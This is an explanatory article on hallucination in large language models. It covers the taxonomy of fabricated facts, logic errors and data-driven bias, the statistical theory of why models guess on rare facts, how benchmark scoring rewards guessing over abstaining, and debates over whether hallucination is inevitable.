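# Hallucination in large language models: logic errors, fabricated facts and data-driven bias, and their consequences in law, medicine and news

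## What hallucination means and the three kinds of error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, from patterns in a very large body of writing, which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Hallucination usually means false or unsupported content that a model presents as true, such as a court case that no court ever heard or a sum that does not add up. The main problem is that the faulty sentence usually reads as well as those around it, so its style gives readers no warning. Older and cruder language models often produced obvious nonsense, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, and readers caught it at once.

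Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces the term to machine translation researchers, who used it for output that was fluent in the target language but disconnected from the source sentence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began using the word for almost any error a chatbot makes, even though these errors have quite different origins. It helps to distinguish three kinds: fabricated facts, logic errors, and bias learned from the model's data.

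### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the string of tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the calculation again. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each round:

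P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07 (invented figures), with the rest divided among other tokens. Always choosing the most probable token would produce "Canberra" every time, but *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that text made only of high-probability choices tends to be surprisingly poor. Most systems therefore draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Sydney" comes up about seven times in a hundred. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so rare tokens come up more often and the risk of a false statement rises. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the model uses it to predict what follows, and the next sentence may well describe the parliament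 building in Sydney. Huang and colleagues compare this accumulation of errors to a snowball.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the token that comes next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is −log P(next token), which is about 0.11 when the model gave the right token a probability of 0.90 and about 2.66 when it gave 0.07. The "right" token is only the one present in the document, so if the document has "Sydney", training makes "Sydney" more probable. Cossio (2025) concludes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that accuracy is never the direct goal of the calculation and results only when a probable continuation is also true.

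After pretraining, a model does little besides continue text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. People then compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Models guess partly because traditional training on instructions supplied a response to every question and left no room for abstention, such as saying "I don't know".

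Calibration and retrieval both affect what a user can do about a model's guessing. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model attaches 80 percent confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 800 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 600 are right, it is overconfident. Even with perfect calibration, the user can't tell from the confidence scores which 200 answers are wrong. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding passages from them to the string of tokens from which the model predicts its answer.

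Retrieval adds a second standard of correctness. Besides factuality, which is agreement with the world, an answer can be judged on faithfulness, which is agreement with the text or instructions the model has received. In an example from Brunello that fails on both, the retrieved passage gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers 1,083 metres. An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. In February 2025, as Shao (2025) recounts in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Conversely, a model can be unfaithful by citing a real source for a claim that is not in it, even if the claim is true (a misgrounded citation).

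### Fabricated facts, logic errors and data-driven bias

A fabricated fact is a specific claim, source, quotation or event that the model made up. For example, a model asked for reading on rural bridges might recommend *Rust and Rural Spans* by Harlow and Venn, a book that does not exist.

A logic error is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, even if every premise is true. For example, given the premises that every nurse at a clinic has had a flu vaccination and that Marta has had one, a model might generate the conclusion that Marta is a nurse there. This does not follow, because she could be the receptionist. The reasoning is invalid even if she does happen to be a nurse.

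Data-driven bias is an error that skews in the same direction across many cases because the training data was skewed that way. For example, a model writing five hundred profiles of engineers from notes that don't state their sex might use "he" in nearly all of them, including most of those about women.

A short answer can contain all three kinds of error. Suppose a hospital's press office gives a model notes saying that Dr. Okafor joined the hospital in 2015, that all the hospital's transplant surgeons hold research posts, and that Dr. Okafor holds a research post. The model writes, "Dr. Okafor joined the hospital in 2015, and his research post makes him one of our transplant surgeons. In 2019 he won the Hallam Prize for surgery." The Hallam Prize is a fabricated fact, because no such prize exists. Concluding that Dr. Okafor is a transplant surgeon is a logic error, because other doctors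 may hold research posts too. Calling Dr. Okafor "he" is data-driven bias, because she is a woman and the pronoun follows the training texts, where most surgeons are men.

Each error needs a different kind of check. A search would show that the prize was made up. Looking up the three notes wouldn't reveal the faulty inference, because all three are true; a reader has to check whether the conclusion follows from them. This one answer isn't enough to tell whether the wrong pronoun reflects a bias or is an isolated mistake. Somebody would have to collect a few hundred such introductions and see whether the pronoun errors mostly go in one direction.

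In May 2023, OpenAI used the word hallucination for both fabricated facts and logic errors. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the company, describes models' "tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty". *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023), the web announcement of the same work, refers to "logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". The paper connects the two ideas by noting that one logical error can derail a much longer solution.

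The experiment behind both texts shows how a logic error can go unnoticed. Lightman and colleagues trained models to grade step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. One grader learned only from whether the final answer was correct, and another learned from people's judgements of some 800,000 individual steps. Checking only the final answer misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right number, but labels on the steps catch it. The second grader picked out correct solutions more often. *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model* lists invalid reasoning that persists with high confidence among the risks specific to models that write out their reasoning.

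The definition of hallucination includes the words "or unsupported" to cover cases like Marta the nurse, where the conclusion is true but the premises do not support it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes this idea furthest and counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no item in the training data entails it or gives evidence for it. Read literally, that would include a sound conclusion that a model draws from two documents together, since neither document supports it alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* uses the word much more narrowly, for cases where a model invents data and attributes them to a source, and counts wrong inferences from the text separately. Two studies that both report a "hallucination rate" may therefore have counted different things.

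### How researchers have classified hallucinations

The oldest common division dates from models that did one job, such as summarising or translating, and always worked from a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. In Brunello's example, the source says that apples could be green, yellow or red, so "Apples could only be blue" is intrinsic and "All apples are delicious!" is extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and keeps factuality separate, because a source may differ from world knowledge. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a completion date for the manuscript that is not in the reference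 text.

Fabricated facts are mostly extrinsic hallucinations. Logic errors have no separate category, because an invalid conclusion counts as another statement that the source does not support.

The old division barely covers questions that people ask chatbots without supplying a source. Huang and colleagues reorganized it around factuality and faithfulness. Factuality hallucinations include contradictions of known facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations include failures to follow an instruction, departures from a supplied text, and logical inconsistency. In their example of logical inconsistency, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides by two and gets x = 3.

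Huang and colleagues define logical inconsistency more narrowly than logic error, as a contradiction between two steps or between the steps and the answer. The inference about Marta is a logic error, but it contradicts nothing, so it falls outside their definition. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations into the same two families as their scheme. Not everyone accepts the scheme's merging of hallucination and factuality. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) holds that the two pose distinct challenges, even though both damage a text's credibility.

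In *AI hallucination*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024) collected 243 pieces of distorted information from ChatGPT, along with the question that prompted each one. Three coders marked the errors against a list that the team refined over several rounds. The final list has eight main types and 31 subtypes. The main types are logic errors, unfounded fabrication, factual errors, reasoning errors, mathematical errors, overfitting, text output errors and other errors. Separating fabrication from factual error makes sense because inventing a book is a different failure from getting a real book's date wrong.

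In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out a finer scheme of 11 types to provide labels for their hallucination-detection software. Two types cover fabrication. A fabricated entity is a thing with no basis in reality, like the "Sapphire Lattice", an undersea crystal network that supposedly turns tropical water turquoise. A fictional attribution is an invented claim or quotation about something real. Another type covers both flawed reasoning and self-contradiction, while factual inference error includes mix-ups of time periods, people, causes and effects.

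| Scheme | Fabricated facts | Logic errors | Data-driven bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic and extrinsic | Mostly extrinsic | No separate type | No type |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual fabrication | Logical inconsistency, where steps contradict each other | A cause, not a type |
| Sun and colleagues | Unfounded fabrication | Logic errors, with reasoning and mathematical errors listed separately | Not among the eight main types |
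| Xu and colleagues | Fabricated entity, fictional attribution | Flawed reasoning, in one type with self-contradiction | No type |

The detector's scores suggest that invention does differ from ordinary error, since invented things seem easier to spot than wrong statements about real ones. On F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, Xu and colleagues' main model scored 81 on fabricated entities and 70 on fictional attributions, but only 36 on errors of factual recall and 27 on factual inference. When Xu and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia, the score rose to 98 for fabricated entities and 52 for factual inference, but hardly changed for factual recall. However, the test errors were artificial. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert them into correct answers, and they concede that such data cannot capture the variety of natural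 mistakes.

The threefold division leaves out some of Huang and colleagues' types. A model that answers a question it was asked to translate, or omits half of a document from its summary, has fabricated nothing and drawn no inference. Popular misconceptions are harder to place. If the training data repeat that Edison invented the light bulb, the model will repeat it too, which Huang and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. This is closest to data-driven bias, because the model did not make the error up but keeps reproducing it from the data.

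Cossio describes a field without a unified framework, and Brunello notes that hallucination has no objective, measurable definition. The closest is a mathematical definition from a paper on the inevitability of hallucination, which Cossio summarises. Let f(s) be the one correct output for an input s, and h[i](s) the model's output after training stage i. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is some s with h[i](s) ≠ f(s). This definition is exact, but it counts every mismatch as a hallucination and so does not distinguish a made-up prize from a bad inference. It also assumes that each input has a single correct output, which is not true of a request for a short introduction of Dr. Okafor.

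### Whether bias counts as hallucination

The empty last column of the table reflects a disagreement. Most researchers treat bias as a cause of error. Huang and colleagues and Cossio list it with other defects of training data, and Shao places biased data in the first of three layers of weakness that let a false answer through. Brunello mentions gender bias under exposure bias, a term used there for a model's tendency to produce text that resembles most of its pretraining data.

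A response can also be biased without containing any false statements. If a model lists ten important physicists and all of them are men, the list is skewed even if every physicist is real and every date is correct. Huang and colleagues see "obvious differences" between bias and hallucination for this kind of reason, and they associate bias mainly with stereotypes and social inequality.

Yet Huang and colleagues also give the best example of biased data leading to hallucination. A news item reports that a Dr. Kim has published a paper on quantum computing, and gives no nationality. The model's summary begins "Dr. Kim from South Korea". Huang and colleagues trace the addition to the association between surname and nationality in the training data. The same guess would be false for the many people named Kim who come from somewhere else, and even when it is right, nothing in the news item supports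 it. The skew in the data is a cause of the error, but the addition is still a hallucination under any of the definitions above that require support in the source.

That reply covers only part of what people mean by bias. Defined as errors that tend in one direction, data-driven bias includes the Dr. Kim example but not the list of physicists. This definition seems right, although it excludes some things that a critic of these systems would rightly complain about.

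The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the three kinds overlap. In any one summary, "from South Korea" is also a fabricated fact. Fabrication is a property of a single statement, a logic error lies in the step between statements, and bias is a pattern over many answers together with its origin in the data. A tidier classification would not mix these levels, but it would miss differences like the one in this example. Suppose two models each summarise 1,000 news items about different people named Kim, and each adds a wrong nationality in 50 of them. One model's errors are spread over thirty countries, and the other's are all "South Korea". Both have an error rate of 5 percent, so a checker who assesses each statement separately will rate them equally. The checker has to compare the errors with one another to see that the second model errs in one direction, and that any decision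 based on its summaries will go wrong for the same people each time.

This may also explain why the schemes built from examples have no type for bias. The coders who worked with Sun and colleagues looked at one question and answer at a time, which does not reveal a lean across answers. Users also tend to judge one answer at a time. *My AI is Lying to Me* sorts 350 reports of hallucination from reviews of AI mobile apps, and the largest group, 38 percent, concerns plain factual errors, which a user can check alone. It is even harder to prove that a lean comes from the training data, as the definition requires, because outsiders can rarely inspect that data. Researchers usually measure the lean and infer its source.

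### Objections to the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the fashion for the word "appalling", because it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. The United Nations University prefers "prediction error". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argue for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

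The most popular alternative term is confabulation, which in neurology means that a patient with a damaged memory fills a gap with a false account, without intending to deceive. Its advantage is that it describes producing statements, whereas hallucination describes a perception. But it also borrows from human psychology, and it suits a made-up book much better than a bad inference about Marta or the wrong pronoun in several hundred engineers' profiles.

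## The unknown birthday and why models invent facts

In May 2025 four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, about one of themselves: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, so "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer. When asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

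Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reported these answers in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and opens with another question, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered that it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are fabricated facts, although the initials do have a real use, as the abbreviation for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

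The *Nature* paper gives two causes for such answers. Pretraining pushes a model towards them even if every sentence in the training data is true, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. The paper supports the first claim with a set of theorems. It supports the second with an argument about incentives and an experiment that covers only part of that argument. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

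### Using a model's probabilities to judge statements

Pretraining text does not label its sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web summary of the preprint, compares the problem to sorting photographs. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, no program would do well, however advanced, because nothing in a picture indicates the date.

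Kalai and colleagues make this precise by connecting two tasks: generating valid statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so anyone can turn it into a judge by choosing a cut-off, accepting the texts above it and rejecting the rest. If that judge makes many mistakes, the theorem shows, the model must also generate many errors. For any model at all:

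err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the probability distribution of the pretraining text, which by assumption contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. The model's own distribution is p̂.
- err is p̂(E), the probability that the model generates an error.
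- err_iiv is the judge's rate of mistakes on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked from E with equal chances. The judge accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the judge accepts. It is the gap between how much probability the model gives those texts and how much they have in the pretraining distribution.

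Suppose a village has 100 people and the only plausible texts are statements of the form "Mia's birthday is 1 April". With 365 possible dates, there are 36,500 such statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. People write about each villager equally often, so each true statement has a probability of 0.01. The training data covers 80 of the villagers.

A well-trained model gives a probability of 0.01 to each of the 80 true statements it has seen. It has no information about the other 20 people's birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about them. Each gets 1/36,500, just under the cut-off of 1/36,400. The judge therefore accepts the 80 statements seen in training and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The model and the pretraining distribution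 both put 0.80 on the accepted statements, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 100/36,400, or about 19.7 percent. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 19.9 percent, because a fifth of the model's statements are about the 20 villagers whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and 364 out of 365 of those are false.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. The errors split half the test equally, so each one that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so that probability is more than twice the error's share of the test. For wrongly rejected truths, doubling their share of the test gives the share of real text that lies below the cut-off. The model's own share below the cut-off differs from this by δ. Valid texts can fill at most |V|/|E| of the model's share,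 because there are at most |V| of them with a probability of no more than 1/|E| each, and the rest must be errors.

The village model could avoid errors altogether by moving all of its probability onto the 80 statements it has seen. The judge would make the same mistakes as before, but δ would rise to |1 − 0.80| = 0.20, and the minimum would fall below zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors in the same way. So the theorem allows models that never err, provided that their probabilities don't match those of the training text.

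Pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch. Suppose a model gives the accepted texts too little total probability. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the training penalty, so training tends to make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to this factor. Once training has settled, the slope, and therefore δ, should be close to zero. This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the two distributions at a single cut-off, and even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

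### Facts that appear once

In the village we could see how much the training data had missed, but nobody can directly count the facts missing from a real corpus. A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 concern a few dozen celebrities and 200 concern people whose birthday comes up only once, perhaps in an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it concerns somebody whose birthday is nowhere else in the corpus. So 20 percent is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next birthday we see will be new.

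That 20 percent is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, c is a prompt such as a question about one person's birthday, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to it. The formula uses the smallest such set, which has 364 members for birthdays.

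In the paper's example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. This figure is rounded. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the formula gives 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or 18.9 percent. With a million examples, the term containing N is much larger and the minimum drops to 7.7 percent, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing. The theorem's second part shows that the minimum is nearly as high as it could be, because there is an efficient way to train a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20 percent in the same case.

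The training method behind the second part memorises every answer that appears even once, and its errors all concern people whose birthdays never appear in the data. The facts seen once only help to estimate how many such people there are. The proof, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, uses the fact that training cannot depend on a date that is not in the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training has ended. Any judge the model supplies then has an expected error rate of one half on those people, the same as a coin toss.

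Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem. The theorem already counts abstention as a valid response and allows any amount of it in the data. A calibrated model learns how often writers decline to give a particular person's birthday, which is unrelated to whether that birthday was in its training data.

By contrast, models rarely get countries' capitals wrong. Each capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate. That alone does not guarantee good answers, but the second part of the theorem shows that a calibrated model with almost no errors is possible here.

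Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a model that generates text without a prompt, and without considering abstention. Their example was a post about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, on what day and why. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it generates. The bound covers only arbitrary facts. There is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because it can learn the rule.

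Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent, half the slope expected from the singleton rate alone. This fits the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum hallucination rate, because the models also became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

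They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent, because the model became overconfident about those examples and generated fewer doubtful statements. But in the two models from the GPT-2 family, repetition at the end of training made hallucination worse, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these percentages may not hold for current chatbots, but the experiments support the general link between rare facts and invention.

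### Why guessing pays

Post-training is meant to correct these errors, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it has removed many of them. They blame the rest on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Under that rule, answering never scores lower than abstaining, because a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average and an abstention earns zero. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would on average earn ten points and make 3,640 false statements. It would still rank above a model that always abstains, which would earn no points but make no false statements.

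Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining. The nine include SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. The exception is WildBench, where another language model marks answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an answer that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 given to a "fair" answer with factual errors or hallucinations. Tests that reward abstention exist, but they seldom appear on the main leaderboards.

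Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, are often reported in a way that works against its designers' intentions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) sort each answer into correct, incorrect or not attempted, and want a model to skip questions when it is not confident. But companies tend to quote the share of correct answers. By that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher than its successor GPT-5-mini, at 20.6 percent against 16.0 percent. However, o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8 percent, because the newer model declined to answer most of them. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

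The claim that grading affects training is more speculative. OpenAI concedes that evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly. Developers choose data, model designs and training methods that raise headline scores, so they may choose methods that encourage guessing. This is plausible, and the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini shows that accuracy alone can favour the less reliable model. However, the paper reports no experiment in which two otherwise identical models were trained under different grading rules to see whether one invents more.

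### Stating the cost of an error

The usual remedy for guessing in human exams is to take points away for wrong answers. Several Indian entrance exams do this, and the American SAT used to. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. With a probability q of being right, the expected score from answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only when q is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). If a mistake loses 3 points, t is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. At 80 percent, answering gains 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points on average, and at 70 percent it loses 0.20 points. A blind guess at a birthday loses almost three points on average. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and guessing is always better than not answering, as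 before.

An examiner can create the same incentives as a penalty for wrong answers by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t, the test-taker should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Giving three quarters of a point for abstaining has the same effect as giving nothing for abstaining and deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

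Penalties of this kind are decades old. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, a scoring rule included in the prompt. Earlier hallucination tests mostly applied the penalty only during marking, so the model could not adapt to it. Without a stated rule, developers can also keep arguing about how cautious a model should be. A hallucination about the safe load of an elevator is worse than one about an acronym, and no single hidden penalty suits both. If the rule is in the prompt, one model can do well under any penalty by guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized and declining to answer when the penalty is high.

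In February 2026 the team tested whether a simple defence against hallucination would raise or lower the scores of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The defence was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". A model that invents a new birthday for Kalai each time would usually fail this check.

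Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it. Under a closed rubric, the model receives only the question.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
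| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but it also removed many errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a closed rubric, the share of wrong answers is the score without a penalty minus the score with a penalty of 1. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from 0.44 to 0.14 but also lost 7 correct answers in every hundred.

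With an open rubric, the check helped all four models at every penalty. When wrong answers carry no penalty, however, the model is told never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains without a penalty, one or two points in a hundred, therefore come from a different procedure. The penalty-1 columns also show that the check improves scores even when the prompt does not state the rule, so much of the benefit comes from penalising errors rather than from telling the model about the penalty.

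Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 without the check scored 0.02 when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.22 when it was included. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions when prompted to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been withholding some answers it could have got right. GPT-5-mini also improved with this kind of prompt in a separate run and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8 percent correct against 20.2 percent.

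But the models did not adjust nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of its answers were correct, not counting replies of "I don't know."

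Rescoring the closed-rubric answers in the table with a penalty of 3 gives about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.8 for GPT-5 and −0.9 for Grok 4. With a penalty of 9, the scores are about −1.8, −2.3, −3.5 and −3.7, respectively. The models had no warning of the penalty, so these scores mainly show how badly their usual behaviour would score where mistakes matter.

### Invented references and unstated penalties

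The singleton rate does not explain invented books and articles well, though they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, yet models often did.

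This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even titles that appear many times in its training data. They explain miscounted letters in the same way, since models process tokens rather than letters. But "poor model" could explain almost any error. The theory predicts how many errors to expect for birthdays, but not for references.

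Models may invent references partly because people ask for works that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala mention prompts that have no true completion, such as a request for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". A request for an article proving some point is similar if nobody has written that article. Even if every real publication on the subject appeared in the training data a hundred times, the correct answer would still be that there is nothing to cite. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why frequent mention of real works does so little to prevent invented ones.

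Open rubrics have a different weakness, which the *Nature* paper acknowledges. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Someone who asks about a drug dose, for example, doesn't specify a penalty for errors. A model might learn to follow stated penalties well in tests but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. The experiment does not rule this out, because it measures behaviour only on test questions. A company could put a threshold in the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, but it would have to choose one level of caution for many different users, which is the problem open rubrics were supposed to avoid.

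The three-way grading is also crude. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer to the birthday question, and so would a guess labelled as a guess. The researchers would like future tests to reward such answers, but their scoring rule does not yet account for them.

Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either. Retrieval supplies many missing facts, but some birthdays are not online. When a search finds nothing, a test that counts only correct answers still rewards making up a date.

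### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, the source of the mathematical definition of hallucination as any mismatch with the one correct output. They list all possible models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on. They then define the "true" answer to each input so that it differs from the output of the model with the same number. The true answer to s0 differs from h0's answer, the true answer to s1 differs from h1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

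The proof is valid and applies to any design and any amount of training. But it uses a ground truth constructed to disagree with every model on the list, so it does not show that models must be wrong about birthdays or anything else people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the same result, then argues that such errors can be made very rare. These claims are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability, for instance if it contains only questions longer than any a person would type.

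Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining, because these are calibrated. OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a weaker model to recognise its limits. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

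Much of the disagreement is about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts it as one. In one of its examples, a model is asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, so any sentence it produces is wrong and a refusal leaves the task undone. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli are closer to OpenAI's position than their title suggests. They grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The model may decline any number of questions, but their result applies once it answers one from outside its training data. They also exempt systems that get information about the truth from another source, such as a database, which covers much of the imaginary program with the calculator.

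A newer result challenges the idea that giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, build on the framework of Kalai and Vempala and find that hallucination is unavoidable for a model with any tendency to produce statements that are not in its training data, which they call innovation. Such a model will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and more training data alone does not prevent it. The miscalibrated village model avoided errors by repeating its 80 known facts and never saying anything new.

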